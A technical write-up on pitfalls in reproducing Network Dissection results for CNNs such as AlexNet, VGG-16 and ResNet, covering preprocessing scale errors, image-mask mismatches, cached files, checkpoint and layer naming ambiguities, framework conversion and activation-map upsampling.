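Network Dissection hides some preprocessing errors because it sets each unit's activation threshold based on that unit's own values. The effects of scale errors can be calculated exactly.

Each convolutional layer in a VGG-16 multiplies its input x by weights W, adds a constant b (the bias) and sets negative results to zero, an operation called ReLU. If the input is k times too large, where k is any positive number, the layer computes

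ReLU(W·kx + b) = k · ReLU(W·x + b/k)

The factor k then passes into the next layer, where the same thing happens. Max-pooling, the other operation between these layers, preserves it. At the end, each unit's activations are k times those of a VGG-16 with correct input and every bias divided by k. The threshold also grows by a factor of k, so the unit's mask is the same in both networks.

A TorchVision VGG-16 that receives input without the final division (k ≈ 57) therefore behaves like the same network with almost no biases. It still responds to the content of each image, so it will probably produce a full set of labels, some of them wrong, with no obvious sign of the error in the report. If the input is instead 57 times too small, the biases are in effect 57 times too large, so many units in the early layers will be on or off regardless of the image, and more of the labels should be wrong.

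The same reasoning applies to a ResNet in evaluation mode, where batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another. It does not apply exactly to the original AlexNet, which includes a normalisation step that depends on the size of the activations.

An error in the mean is equivalent to a change in the first layer's biases, except near the edges of the image, where the network pads its input with zeros. Away from the edges, a first-layer unit's values all shift by the same amount, the threshold shifts with them, and the mask stays the same. Deeper layers can change, but a gap of 0.10 standard deviations in one channel seems unlikely to change many labels. It could still change the count by a few, because some units, like the 23 near misses on the MIT report page for conv3, are close to the cutoff. Finding how many units a particular mean would push over the cutoff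 requires measurement.

### Pairing images with masks

Even with the correct input, a score is meaningless if the program compares an activation map with another image's mask. The original pipeline goes through Broden twice, first to record activations and later to read the labels, and matches them only by their position in the sequence. This works because both passes use the same order, but a re-implementation that shuffles the images in either pass will match activation maps with the wrong labels.

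A complete shuffle would be obvious. If a unit is active on a share a of all pixels and an unrelated concept covers a share g, their expected IoU is

ag / (a + g − ag)

Chance overlap can't exceed a, however common the concept is. With a = 0.005, the limit is 0.005, an eighth of the cutoff. The actual limit varies a little, partly because some concepts, such as sky, tend to appear in the same part of the picture, but almost all detectors would still disappear.

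An off-by-one error in matching activation maps to label masks could be hard to spot. Broden has about 140 images per texture, and each texture label covers a whole image. If a re-implementation sorted these images by class, only about one in 140 would get the wrong texture. Most object masks would be wrong, because they depend on where objects are in each image. The report would then show many texture detectors and few object detectors, which could be mistaken for a finding about the network. Storing the file name with each activation map prevents such mismatches.

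Many training programs drop the last batch if it is incomplete. With Broden's 63,305 images and the original batch size of 64, this would lose nine images. That is negligible for most concepts, but one of the rarest classes could lose a noticeable part of its total. To prevent this, Bau and colleagues made both the Caffe program and the wrapper stop with an error if they haven't processed every image.

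The program that records activations can be limited to one split (a subset of the images), but the program that reads the labels always starts at the beginning of the full dataset. Setting a split would therefore pair activations with the wrong labels. This mismatch should cause a crash when the activations run out, so the error is unlikely to reach a published table. A re-implementation that uses one split for both activations and labels would run without errors, but its scores would come from fewer images than the published ones.

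The PyTorch wrapper can also save activations under the wrong layer name. It collects activations in the order the network computes them but assigns layer names in the order the user listed them. If the user asks for layer4 and then layer3 of a ResNet, the file called layer4 contains the activations of layer3 and vice versa. The wrapper takes the expected dimensions from the same mismatched list, so it raises no error. Listing layers from input to output avoids the problem.

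### Training mode

PyTorch networks have a training mode and an evaluation mode, and a newly built network starts in training mode. In that mode, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images instead of the values stored during training. In a batch of 64, each image's activation map therefore depends partly on the other 63 images. PyTorch also updates the stored values, by default replacing a tenth of the old value with each batch. Broden fills 990 batches of 64, and after 44 of them the original values contribute less than 1% of the stored ones. If the same network is later switched to evaluation mode, it will normalise with values computed from Broden instead of those from its original training.

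The original Caffe code loads networks in test mode, and the PyTorch wrapper switches to evaluation mode even for weights that users supply themselves. *CLIP dissect* instead asks users who add a model to load it in evaluation mode. A standard VGG-16 has the same convolutional activations in both training and evaluation mode, because it has no batch normalisation and applies dropout, which randomly switches off values during training, only after the last convolutional layer. A ResNet's activations differ between the modes, so someone who forgot to switch to evaluation mode could reproduce the published VGG figures, fail to reproduce the ResNet ones and wrongly blame the checkpoint.

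### Files left over from earlier runs

Recording activations is slow, so dissection programs save them and reuse the files. The caching error mentioned earlier can arise in *CLIP dissect* because the program loads any saved file with the right name, and the name may stay the same when the pipeline changes. The user must then delete the old file by hand. The same repository does check CLIP's downloaded weights before reusing them. It computes a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, and downloads the file again if the checksum doesn't match.

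The original pipeline identifies saved activations only by the output folder, normally named after the model, and the layer name. If a user changes the dataset, resolution or weights but keeps those names, the script skips recording and reuses the old activations. The later steps read the dataset's location from a file saved with those activations, so they still match them with the correct labels. The user therefore gets a correct report for the previous settings and mistakes it for one on the new settings.

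This mistake is especially easy to make with the script for PyTorch models. The script sets the architecture to AlexNet near the top, and a comment lists SqueezeNet and ResNet-18 as alternatives. It dissects the layer called "features", which both AlexNet and SqueezeNet have in TorchVision. A user who changes the architecture to SqueezeNet but forgets to rename the output folder will get AlexNet's results again.

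Three further details of the released code make old results hard to remove:

- The script has a "force" option for repeating a step, but it doesn't repeat the recording of activations. The script starts the recording program as requested, and that program exits at once when it finds the old files.
- Bau and colleagues tell users that they can delete the large intermediate files after a run. If someone does this and then runs the script with new settings, it computes new activations and new pixel counts but keeps the old table of labels, because that table still exists.
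- A user who edits the share of active values from 0.5% to 1% also gets the old result. The pixel counts have the share in their file name, but the script accepts a file with any share.

The remedy is to use a new output folder for every change of settings. The saved information can help identify an old folder because it includes the dataset, the weights file and the mean, but it doesn't include the wrapper's division by 57.12. The programs were also meant to save the code version, but it is missing from every record because they never load the Python module needed to look it up, and they ignore the resulting error.

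### Differences between identical runs

Two runs with the same files and settings can differ slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on its order, and a graphics card may add the same numbers in a different order each time. These differences can change a mask only where an activation lies almost exactly at the threshold.

By a rough estimate, rounding could switch only about six of a unit's values in AlexNet's conv5 between active and inactive, compared with about 53,500 values above the threshold. This assumes that values become exponentially rarer as they get larger and that rounding changes each value by at most one part in 100,000. With 16-bit numbers, which many programs use for speed, the error is closer to one part in 2,000, and about 280 values could switch, or half a percent of the active values. The CLIP code in *CLIP dissect* can use 16-bit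 numbers without an explicit request, since it converts CLIP to 32-bit numbers on an ordinary processor but not on a graphics card.

The original code also has a flaw that could make its counts vary. It divides the images among four parallel workers that write to one shared table of pixel counts, about 1.5 GB. Each worker first sets the whole table to zero, including the other workers' parts, so a worker that starts late can erase counts that another has already written. Those images then drop out of the score. The workers start almost together, so probably only a few dozen of the 63,305 images are lost. Changing the number of workers in the script from four to one removes the risk.

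Deliberate randomness is less of a concern. The original code estimates each unit's threshold by random sampling, but it fixes the seed (the number that determines the random sequence), so the same activations give the same thresholds. The user chooses the seed for the rotation test, and anyone comparing individual rotated units needs to know which seed was used.

Rounding and lost images change the results too little to explain differences like the 6% to 8% between the two VGG-16 checkpoints in the earlier comparison. If two supposedly identical runs differ by that much, a leftover file or a changed setting is a much more likely cause.

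## Checkpoints and layers that share a name

Two people can load Broden the same way and still dissect different networks. A description such as "ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet" fits several weight files, and the networks they belong to don't always have the same layers. Even when both people use the same file, "last convolutional layer" can mean several outputs with different grids or numbers of units.

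### Two ResNet-152 models in one repository

Bau and colleagues used two ResNet-152 models trained on ImageNet. The "torch" in one of the file names suggests that the model was converted from Torch, the framework that preceded PyTorch.

| | ResNet-152-model_imagenet | resnet-152-torch-imagenet |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer dissected | res5c | caffe.Eltwise_510 |
| Layers in the team's list of results | 5 | 7 |
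| Sample result file in the repository | yes | no |
| Fetched by the download script | no | yes |
| Name in charts | ResNet152-ImageNet | ResNet152-ImageNet |

The plotting code maps both file names to the same label, so a chart doesn't show which model a bar belongs to. It does the same with two ResNet-152 models trained on Places365.

Anyone who dissects the ResNet fetched by the download script and checks the result against the sample file is comparing two different models. Their weights probably come from separate training runs, because Facebook trained its own ResNets in Torch, while "res5c" is the layer name in the Caffe models that ResNet's inventors released at Microsoft. If the training runs were separate, only the two models' totals can be compared, not individual units.

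The published figures for the ImageNet ResNet, 858 detector units and 75 unique object detectors, could belong to either model. The repository also includes a data file that lists the results for every network in the conference paper by internal name. That file is more useful than the chart for identifying which ResNet the team used.

The list of results also has two files for the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 trained on Places205, and two for the last layer of the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. One file in each pair is marked "backup", with no explanation of how it differs from the other.

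### Two versions of AlexNet

The AlexNet in the 2017 papers is Caffe's reference model. TorchVision's AlexNet has different numbers of units in three of its five convolutional layers:

| Layer | Caffe AlexNet | TorchVision AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 64 |
| conv2 | 256 | 192 |
| conv3 | 384 | 384 |
| conv4 | 384 | 256 |
| conv5 | 256 | 256 |

PyTorch's *AlexNet* page describes TorchVision's version as "slightly different from the original one" and based on a later paper, *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*. TorchVision's version has no normalisation layers (PyTorch, *Source code for torchvision.models.alexnet*). The Caffe model has two, which scale a value down if neighbouring channels are strongly active at the same position. The Caffe model also splits some layers into halves, so a unit in conv5 receives input from only half the channels of conv4,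 rather than from all of them as in TorchVision's version.

Both versions have 256 units in conv5, the layer that most comparisons use, so a result such as "50 of 256 units" doesn't show which version it came from. The quickest way to tell the versions apart is to count the units in conv1.

The MIT team's PyTorch wrapper loads TorchVision's AlexNet by default, so running it unchanged does not repeat the 2017 measurement on the ImageNet AlexNet. In the forum thread *Is AlexNet pretrained on Imagenet with LRN layers*, a user re-implementing a 2015 paper asked for the original AlexNet with its normalisation layers and was told that TorchVision has only the later version.

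Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet on Places205 with batch normalisation added to every convolutional layer. Its accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% without batch normalisation, but its interpretability fell significantly. A change with almost no effect on accuracy can therefore have a large effect on dissection results. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would spread concepts over several units. Neither dissection paper tests removing AlexNet's normalisation layers, and Caffe's layers work differently from batch normalisation, so this result doesn't predict how many detectors TorchVision's AlexNet should have.

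VGG-16 also requires care. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists one version without batch normalisation (71.59% accuracy on ImageNet) and one with it (73.36%). The 2017 target is the version without it. The page also lists a third file, VGG16_Weights.IMAGENET1K_FEATURES, with no accuracy figure. Its weights differ from those of the standard TorchVision VGG-16, although the word "features" makes it look like the right choice for dissection, which doesn't need a classifier.

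### TorchVision's weight versions

For ResNet-50, TorchVision has two sets of ImageNet weights, which PyTorch's *resnet50* describes in detail:

| | IMAGENET1K_V1 | IMAGENET1K_V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 76.13% | 80.86% |
| Training | "simple training recipe" | TorchVision's newer recipe |
| Bundled resizing | shorter side to 256 pixels | shorter side to 232 pixels |
| Bundled crop | central 224 by 224 pixels | central 224 by 224 pixels |
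| Parameters | 25,557,032 | 25,557,032 |
| File size | 97.8 MB | 97.8 MB |
| Loaded by | `pretrained=True` | `weights="DEFAULT"` |

Two checkpoints for the same architecture can have the same size and work with the same code, so loading the wrong one causes no error. TorchVision's file names end in a short hash of the contents (the AlexNet file is called alexnet-owt-7be5be79). The hash identifies the weights more reliably than the architecture name does.

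PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) announced the newer recipe. A contributor then posted the command that produced the 80.86%, and Lightrun's *Improve the accuracy of classification models by using SOTA recipes and primitives* reprints the command. Training ran for 600 epochs (passes over the training images). The program applied a random distortion to each image and, with 10% probability, erased a random rectangle from it. It also used label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class.

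Before version 0.13 of TorchVision, users loaded pretrained weights with `pretrained=True`. While planning a replacement, the developers asked users whether the old argument should keep loading the old weights or switch to the best available ones (the discussion is copied in Lightrun's *Use pretrained=True to load the best available pre-trained weights*). The developers kept the old weights, so an old dissection script still loads V1 as long as TorchVision accepts the argument.

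Updating a script can change which checkpoint it loads. TorchVision now prints a warning that the old command is deprecated. The warning lists IMAGENET1K_V1 as the equivalent new setting and DEFAULT as the way to get the most up-to-date weights. For ResNet-18, both settings load the same weights, because TorchVision has only one set. For ResNet-50, a user who picks DEFAULT to get rid of the warning loads a different checkpoint. DEFAULT may also point to different weights in later versions, so a paper that reports only "default weights" doesn't identify a network unless it gives the TorchVision version too.

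ResNet-152 also has two sets of weights, with accuracies of 78.31% and 82.28%. Together with the MIT team's two models, that makes at least four candidates for "ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet". TorchVision's models also differ from the original design. Some ResNet blocks halve the width and height of the grid by moving a filter two positions at a time. In the original paper, this is a 1 by 1 filter, which reads only one position in four. According to PyTorch, TorchVision takes these two-position steps with the following 3 by 3 filter instead, whose windows overlap and cover every position. The number of units and the size of the final grid stay the same.

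Other libraries add further checkpoints. *ResNet strikes back* (2021) presents three more training recipes for ResNet-50, lasting 100, 300 and 600 epochs, for the timm library. The recipes include blending two photographs, or pasting part of one into the other, and training the network to recognise both classes in the result.

The bundled image transforms can also cause problems, because they were designed for classification. The V1 transform enlarges a 224-pixel Broden image to 256 pixels and cuts 16 off each side, so only 77% of the picture reaches the network, while the label mask still covers all of it. Stretching the activation map over the full mask then moves responses near the edge by up to 14 pixels. The V2 transform keeps 93% of the picture and moves them by up to 4. For dissection, a user should keep the transform's colour scaling and leave out the resizing and cropping.

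### What a new recipe might do to the units

PyTorch publishes accuracies for V1 and V2 but no dissection scores, and the 2017 papers are older than the V2 recipe. The nearest evidence comes from the AlexNet variants that Bau and colleagues trained on Places205. When they left out dropout, accuracy fell only from about 50.0% to 49.2%, but the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

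The V2 recipe changes more things at once than either of these experiments, and its effect on interpretability could go in either direction. Erasing parts of images might lead a network to spread its representation of an object over several units, while longer training might produce more specialised units. V2's accuracy is 4.7 percentage points higher, but that doesn't imply it is more interpretable, since batch normalisation raised accuracy and lowered interpretability. Dissecting V1 and V2 with the same code would show how these two checkpoints differ. Finding out whether the recipe caused the difference would require several training runs with each recipe.

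Zhou and colleagues also took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept. When the network was trained on Places first and then ImageNet, 135 did. Some units changed drastically, including one that had responded to white dogs and ended up responding to waterfalls. A fine-tuned checkpoint therefore still resembles its parent unit by unit, but almost half the labels may be different.

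### Conversion between frameworks

Someone who wants the exact 2017 weights in a modern framework has to convert them, and conversion can change what a network computes. *DeltaNN* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) compared three image classifiers across frameworks, compilers and hardware. In the worst cases, the versions in two frameworks gave different labels for every image. In *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023), the same team converted MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3 among PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite. Some converted models crashed, and others gave different labels from the original for up to 100% of images.

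Small conversion errors are more worrying for dissection than errors that make every label wrong, because they are harder to notice. When the team converted an InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite, the converter introduced small errors into the weights, which reduced accuracy. The difference between the two versions disappeared after the team repaired the fault. Neither study covers conversion from Caffe, and both measure predicted labels, so their percentages don't show how many units dissection would assign to a different concept.

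Converting a ResNet from Caffe to TorchVision can go wrong without an error message. The Caffe weights all fit into TorchVision's ResNet, because stride doesn't affect the size of a filter. But the two models apply the stride of 2 in different convolutions, so the converted network's activations are wrong.

The first pooling layer adds another difference. It takes the maximum over windows of 3 by 3 values, moves two positions at a time and reduces a grid of 112 by 112. Caffe starts the first window at position 0 and rounds the number of windows up. TorchVision adds a border of one position, starts the first window there and rounds down. Both produce a grid of 56 by 56:

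- Caffe: ⌈(112 − 3) / 2⌉ + 1 = 56
- TorchVision: ⌊(112 + 2 − 3) / 2⌋ + 1 = 56

The output shapes match, but TorchVision's windows sit one position (two input pixels) further up and to the left. Comparing the output values would reveal this offset, but checking only the dimensions would not.

VGG-16 is safer to convert because it has no residual blocks and its 2-by-2 pooling windows divide every grid evenly, so rounding never matters. The converted VGG-16 in Chormai and colleagues' comparison therefore avoids both problems, although its input must still match Caffe's colour format.

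### Which output to record

The 2017 papers compare networks at the "last convolutional layer". Bau and colleagues give the exact names in their code. The last column of this table lists the closest position in TorchVision's models:

| Network | Layer in the 2017 code | Units | Grid | TorchVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | features.11 |
| VGG-16 | conv5_3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | features.29 |
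| GoogLeNet | inception_5b-output | 1,024 | 7 × 7 | inception5b |
| ResNet-152 | res5c or caffe.Eltwise_510 | 2,048 | 7 × 7 | layer4 |

The code also contains a second list of layers, for tests that use a network's activations as input to another classifier. That list gives pool5 for AlexNet and ResNet and fc7 for VGG-16. The detector counts come from other layers, and fc7 is not convolutional.

#### Before or after pooling

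The MIT team's PyTorch wrapper doesn't record conv5 of AlexNet. It records the output of "features", TorchVision's name for the whole stack of convolutional and pooling layers. The last step in that stack is max-pooling over windows of 3 by 3, which move two positions at a time and reduce the grid from 13 by 13 to 6 by 6:

| | conv5 | "features" |
|---|---|---|
| Values per image and unit | 169 | 36 |
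| Width of one grid cell in a 227-pixel image | 17 pixels | 38 pixels |
| Values per unit over all of Broden | 10.7 million | 2.3 million |
| Values in the top 0.5% | 53,500 | 11,400 |

Pooling also spreads strong responses over a larger area. Neighbouring windows overlap, so one high value in conv5 can become the maximum of up to four windows. A response that covered 0.6% of the image then covers up to 11%. Because the threshold still selects the top 0.5% of values, the unit's mask has fewer, larger patches. If every strong response were a single isolated cell, the conv5 mask would mark about 53,500 places in Broden and the pooled mask about 6,000.

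Scores for small objects and parts should drop most, since a patch at least 38 pixels wide can't fit closely around a lamp or an eye. Textures and scenes cover whole images, so their scores probably depend less on the grid. A user of the wrapper could therefore find fewer object detectors than the 2017 papers report and wrongly attribute the difference to PyTorch or TorchVision's weights.

The wrapper looks up only the top-level parts of a network, which in AlexNet are "features", "avgpool" and "classifier". A user who wants conv5 has to edit the code, because changing the layer name in the wrapper's settings can't select it.

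The last operation in "features" varies among other TorchVision models. In VGG-16 it is also pooling, so the grid is 7 by 7 instead of 14 by 14. SqueezeNet's "features" ends without pooling, and DenseNet's ends with batch normalisation, before the final ReLU. For ResNet-18, the team's example script records "layer4", which has no pooling at the end and corresponds to res5c.

#### Before or after the ReLU

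Setting negative values to zero doesn't change which values are in a unit's top 0.5% if more than 0.5% of them are positive. It can still change the mask, because the program enlarges the activation map before it applies the threshold, and each value in the enlarged map depends on neighbouring values in the original.

Suppose one cell has a value of 10, its neighbour has −10 and the threshold is 5. The interpolated value drops to 5 a quarter of the way from the first cell's centre to the second's. After a ReLU, the neighbour is 0, so the value drops to 5 only halfway across, and the active patch extends twice as far in that direction. Recording activations before the ReLU therefore gives smaller masks, and a unit near the 0.04 cutoff could gain or lose its label.

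In the standard Caffe definition of AlexNet, the ReLU overwrites the output of conv5. The original program reads the values after the whole network has run, so its "conv5" values are taken after the ReLU, even though the name suggests the output before it. The table above therefore lists features.11, the ReLU, and not features.10, the convolution. Whether the caffe.Eltwise_510 values are also taken after a ReLU depends on whether the converted model's definition file also has a ReLU that overwrites them.

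TorchVision's AlexNet also overwrites values, and the recorded activations can depend on the hardware. PyTorch users normally record activations with a hook, a function that runs as soon as a layer has finished. If a user attaches the wrapper's hook to the convolution and runs the script on a graphics card, the hook copies the values to main memory before the ReLU changes them, so the script saves activations from before the ReLU. On an ordinary processor, the same line of code makes no copy, so the ReLU overwrites the recorded values and the script saves activations from after it. Attaching the hook to the ReLU gives the same values on both.

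#### Inside or after a residual block

A residual block in ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 applies three convolutions, adds the block's input to the result and then applies a ReLU. In the last block, the convolutions have 512, 512 and 2,048 units. Strictly, the last convolution is the third of these, but res5c is the sum of its output and the block's input. Both have the same number of units and the same grid, so their dimensions can't be used to tell them apart.

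The last convolution's output contains only what the last block adds, while the sum also contains what earlier blocks computed. A unit in the sum could therefore respond to dogs because of an earlier block, even if the last convolution contributes almost nothing to that response. Someone who picks one of the narrower convolutions by mistake will notice sooner, because a layer with 512 units can't contain the published count of 858 detector units.

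### Variation between training runs

The same layer ends up with different weights in two training runs, even with the same architecture, data and recipe, because the runs start from different random values. To see how much this matters, Bau and colleagues trained their Places205 AlexNet three more times, producing Repeat1 to Repeat3. All three networks had an accuracy of nearly 50.0%. They report "similar levels of interpretability" for both unique detectors and detector units.

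The counts appear only as bars in a chart, so "similar" could mean within two concepts or within ten. The team's list of result files includes a fourth run, repeat4, that the papers don't discuss. The individual results would give exact counts, but three or four runs allow only a rough estimate of the spread. With three runs and normally distributed counts, a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the observed value to six times that value. The experiment also covers only one architecture, trained on scenes. *ResNet strikes back* covers many more random seeds for ImageNet networks, but it measures variation in accuracy rather than in concept counts.

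This variation matters for claims about architectures. The 2017 ranking uses one trained network for each combination of architecture and training data, so chance could explain a small gap between neighbours in the ranking. It is much less likely to explain the large gap between AlexNet and ResNet.

Concept counts from separately trained networks may differ without any error, but training variation can't explain different counts on the same checkpoint, because its weights are fixed. If a published count is 40 and a re-run on the same file gives 46, the difference comes from the images, the labels, the layer, the code or its settings, and a researcher can find the cause and correct it.

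## Input resolution and the enlargement of activation maps

Dissecting the same layer of the same checkpoint can still give different results, depending on the input image size and the method used to enlarge the activation map to the size of the label mask. Both affect the IoU, though image size changes the activations themselves and the enlargement method changes only where they fall on the image.

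### The three sizes of Broden

Bau and colleagues offer Broden in three sizes. In their instructions, they assign the 227-pixel version to AlexNet and the 224-pixel version to VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet, but they don't assign the 384-pixel version to any network.

An input width of 227 pixels suits AlexNet's first layer, whose 11-pixel windows move four pixels at a time. Exactly 55 windows fit across 227 pixels, while 54 fit across 224 with one pixel left over. In the Caffe model, the first pooling layer rounds its output size up, so conv5 has a 13 by 13 grid at either input size.

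The example commands for the Caffe script include a resolution setting, but the script only prints it in the log and never passes it to the program that records activations. That program uses whatever images are in the dataset folder. A user who asks for 227 and points the script at the 224-pixel folder therefore gets a normal-looking conv5 report, with the wrong size in the log. The saved settings also give 227, because the program copies that number from the network's definition file. Only the dataset path shows which images the network received.

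The opposite mistake, running VGG-16 on the 227-pixel images, should stop the Caffe program, because Caffe's pooling layers round up and make the final grid too large for the fully connected layers. TorchVision's pooling layers round down, so the same mistake causes no error there.

The label masks are smaller than the images. According to comments in the scoring code, they are 192 by 192 pixels, half the width of the largest images. The positions below are in image pixels, and halving both the image and the mask leaves the IoU almost unchanged.

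### Squashing and cropping

Most photographs aren't square, so someone who rebuilds Broden has to squash or crop them. The helper code for ADE squashes them by default. Squashing a 640 by 480 pixel photograph keeps all its content but turns a round wheel into an ellipse three quarters as wide as it is high. That is the most distortion TorchVision's usual training crops produce, since their aspect ratios range from 3:4 to 4:3. Wider photographs are distorted more.

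Squashing preserves the share of the picture that an object covers, while cropping changes it and can remove objects near the edge. A square crop from the middle of a 640 by 480 photograph discards a quarter of it. Classes with few images could lose a noticeable part of their labels.

Whichever method a user picks, the masks need the same treatment as the images. Suppose a program crops this photograph but squashes its mask. After resizing to 224 pixels, the left and right edges of the cropped image each correspond to a position 28 pixels inside the mask's matching edge. The middle still matches, so a quick look at a few centred objects might not reveal the mistake.

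The ADE helper also has a cropping option, but it doesn't work for square output. It squashes the photograph anyway, then selects an empty region of the label map because it calculates a margin from the number of label layers instead of the map's height.

### What a larger image changes

A convolutional layer applies the same filters to an image of any size, so a larger image produces a larger grid. The receptive field stays the same in pixels and therefore covers a smaller part of the picture. These figures follow from the window sizes and strides of the Caffe models:

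| Layer | Grid at the usual size | Grid at 384 pixels | Receptive field | Share of image width, usual size | Share at 384 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | 13 × 13 | 23 × 23 | 163 pixels | 72% | 42% |
| VGG-16 conv5_3 | 14 × 14 | 24 × 24 | 196 pixels | 88% | 51% |
| ResNet-152 res5c | 7 × 7 | 12 × 12 | 1,507 pixels | all | all |

The finer grid should help units that respond to small objects, because their masks can follow the outlines more closely. But a dog that is 64 pixels wide in the 224-pixel version of an image is 110 pixels wide in the 384-pixel version, and the filters stay the same size. A unit that responds to the smaller dog may therefore respond less to the larger one. Because of these opposing effects, a higher resolution could raise or lower the number of detectors.

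Running the 384-pixel images through the released Caffe networks also requires changing the networks' definition files, because the fully connected layers accept only one input size. A user can remove those layers, since they aren't needed to dissect a convolutional layer.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, examined how object size affects classification. Standard training enlarges a random part of each photograph, which makes objects look bigger in training than in testing. The researchers found that, for a given test size, training on smaller images improved accuracy, as did a short period of extra training at the test size. TorchVision's developers adopted the idea in their newer ResNet-50 recipe, which trains on crops of 176 pixels, although users normally test the network at 224.

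Even at the prescribed Broden size of 224 pixels, objects appear smaller than in an ordinary ImageNet test, which resizes the image to 256 pixels and crops it to 224. Squashing the whole 640 by 480 photograph into a 224-pixel square makes each object 12% shorter and 34% narrower than in that test. This doesn't make 224 the wrong choice for reproducing the published counts, but using the network's native resolution doesn't guarantee that objects appear at the same size as in the ordinary test.

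Networks for very small images are an extreme case. In *CIFAR10-32x32*, GitHub user rahimentezari (2020) wanted to dissect a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and built a 32-pixel version of Broden to match the network's input size. At that resolution, an object that covers 1% of a picture has only ten pixels, and the last convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16 has a 2-by-2 grid. The resulting labels can't be compared with those from an ImageNet network.

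### Where a grid cell belongs in the picture

To enlarge a map, a program first assigns each cell a position in the picture, called an anchor, and then fills in the pixels between anchors. Bau and colleagues use the centre of the cell's receptive field, which their code finds by going through the network layer by layer. Let c be the centre of the first cell and j the distance between neighbouring cells, both in image pixels. At the input, c = 0 and j = 1. A layer with windows of width w, stride t and padding p changes them to

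c′ = c + j · ((w − 1)/2 − p)

j′ = j · t

For AlexNet, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The first convolution (w = 11, t = 4, p = 0) gives c = 5 and j = 4.
2. The first pooling layer (w = 3, t = 2, p = 0) gives c = 9 and j = 8.
3. The second convolution has enough padding to leave c at 9.
4. The second pooling layer gives c = 17 and j = 16.
5. The last three convolutions also have enough padding to change nothing.

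The 13 anchors in each row of conv5 are therefore at pixels 17, 33 and so on up to 209. The program extends the values at the outermost anchors to the edge of the picture.

A generic image resize ignores the network's layers and spreads the cells over the whole picture. There are two common conventions for this. With aligned corners, the first and last cells sit exactly on the first and last pixels. With half-pixel centres, each cell sits in the middle of an equal share of the picture. For a grid of 7 by 7 and an image of 224 pixels, cell i (counting from 0) is at

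- aligned corners: i · 223/6
- half-pixel centres: (i + 0.5) · 32 − 0.5

| Convention | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned corners | 0 | 37.2 | 74.3 | 111.5 | 148.7 | 185.8 | 223 |
| Half-pixel centres | 15.5 | 47.5 | 79.5 | 111.5 | 143.5 | 175.5 | 207.5 |

Aligned corners and half-pixel centres place the middle of the activation map at the same point in the image, but their positions for the outermost cells differ by 15.5 pixels. Aligned corners also put the cells further apart, so an active patch away from the edges covers about 35% more pixels. PyTorch's interpolation function used aligned corners by default up to version 0.3.1 and has used half-pixel centres since. A port that relies on the default can therefore produce different masks after an upgrade from 0.3.1 or earlier.

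How far a generic resize departs from the original method depends on the network. The next table applies the layer-by-layer rule to the standard Caffe definitions and compares the result with half-pixel centres:

| Layer | Anchors in the original method | Half-pixel centres | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet conv5 | 17 to 209 | 8.2 to 217.8 | 8.8 at the edges, 0 in the middle |
| VGG-16 conv5_3 | 8 to 216 | 7.5 to 215.5 | 0.5 throughout |
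| GoogLeNet inception_5b | 30 to 222 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 14.5 throughout |
| ResNet-152 res5c | 2 to 194 | 15.5 to 207.5 | 13.5 throughout |

Replacing the original enlargement method with a generic resize makes almost no difference for VGG-16. With 224-pixel input, it moves GoogLeNet's masks about 14 pixels up and 14 to the left, and ResNet's about 14 pixels down and 14 to the right. These shifts come from the padding. GoogLeNet has four pooling layers without padding, and each moves the first cell's centre further down and to the right. ResNet has only one such layer, and its later layers reduce the grid without moving the first cell.

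These shifts follow from arithmetic, and nobody has published their effect on the counts. They could change how architectures rank, because a port might lower one network's scores without affecting another's. If the faster enlargement function in CSAILVision's NetDissect Lite uses half-pixel centres, as image-resizing functions usually do, it should have hardly affected the VGG-16 counts that Chormai and colleagues obtained with the port. In that case, their results can't show how well the port reproduces a ResNet.

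The original anchors may not be better. The centre of the receptive field is the right place for an anchor if a filter weights both sides of its window equally, but training doesn't enforce this. A ResNet could learn filters that favour the lower right of each window to compensate for anchors that sit too far up and to the left. A generic resize might then align its masks better with the objects.

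The PyTorch wrapper that Bau and colleagues provide doesn't use the exact rule either. According to a comment in the code, it uses "some heuristics to compute the approximate RF" (receptive field). It divides the picture into equal cells and places an anchor in the middle of each. For a 7 by 7 grid, these anchors are within half a pixel of half-pixel centres. For AlexNet, the wrapper calculates the cell width for 224-pixel images, although the accompanying script supplies 227-pixel ones. It then rounds down twice, once for the cell width and once for the smaller masks. The anchors for the pooled 6 by 6 grid run from 18 to about 198, while the receptive-field centres run from 31 to 191. Comparing the wrapper with the Caffe program therefore tests a different enlargement method as well as a different framework.

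### Filling in the pixels between anchors

Two programs with the same anchors can still produce different masks if they use different interpolation methods. *Upsampling Map*, a guide to the separate Python toolbox DNNBrain, describes the enlargement as using "some interpolate method". According to *dnn_rf_us*, DNNBrain's documentation for its command-line tool, the user must choose a method, and the options include nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic.

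Take a single cell with a value of 10, surrounded by zeros, in a grid whose cells are 32 pixels apart. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the 10 to a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation produces a peak that falls off in all directions, so the size of the active patch depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Active pixels, nearest-neighbour | Active pixels, bilinear |
|---|---|---|
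| 5 | 1,024 | 628 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1,958 |

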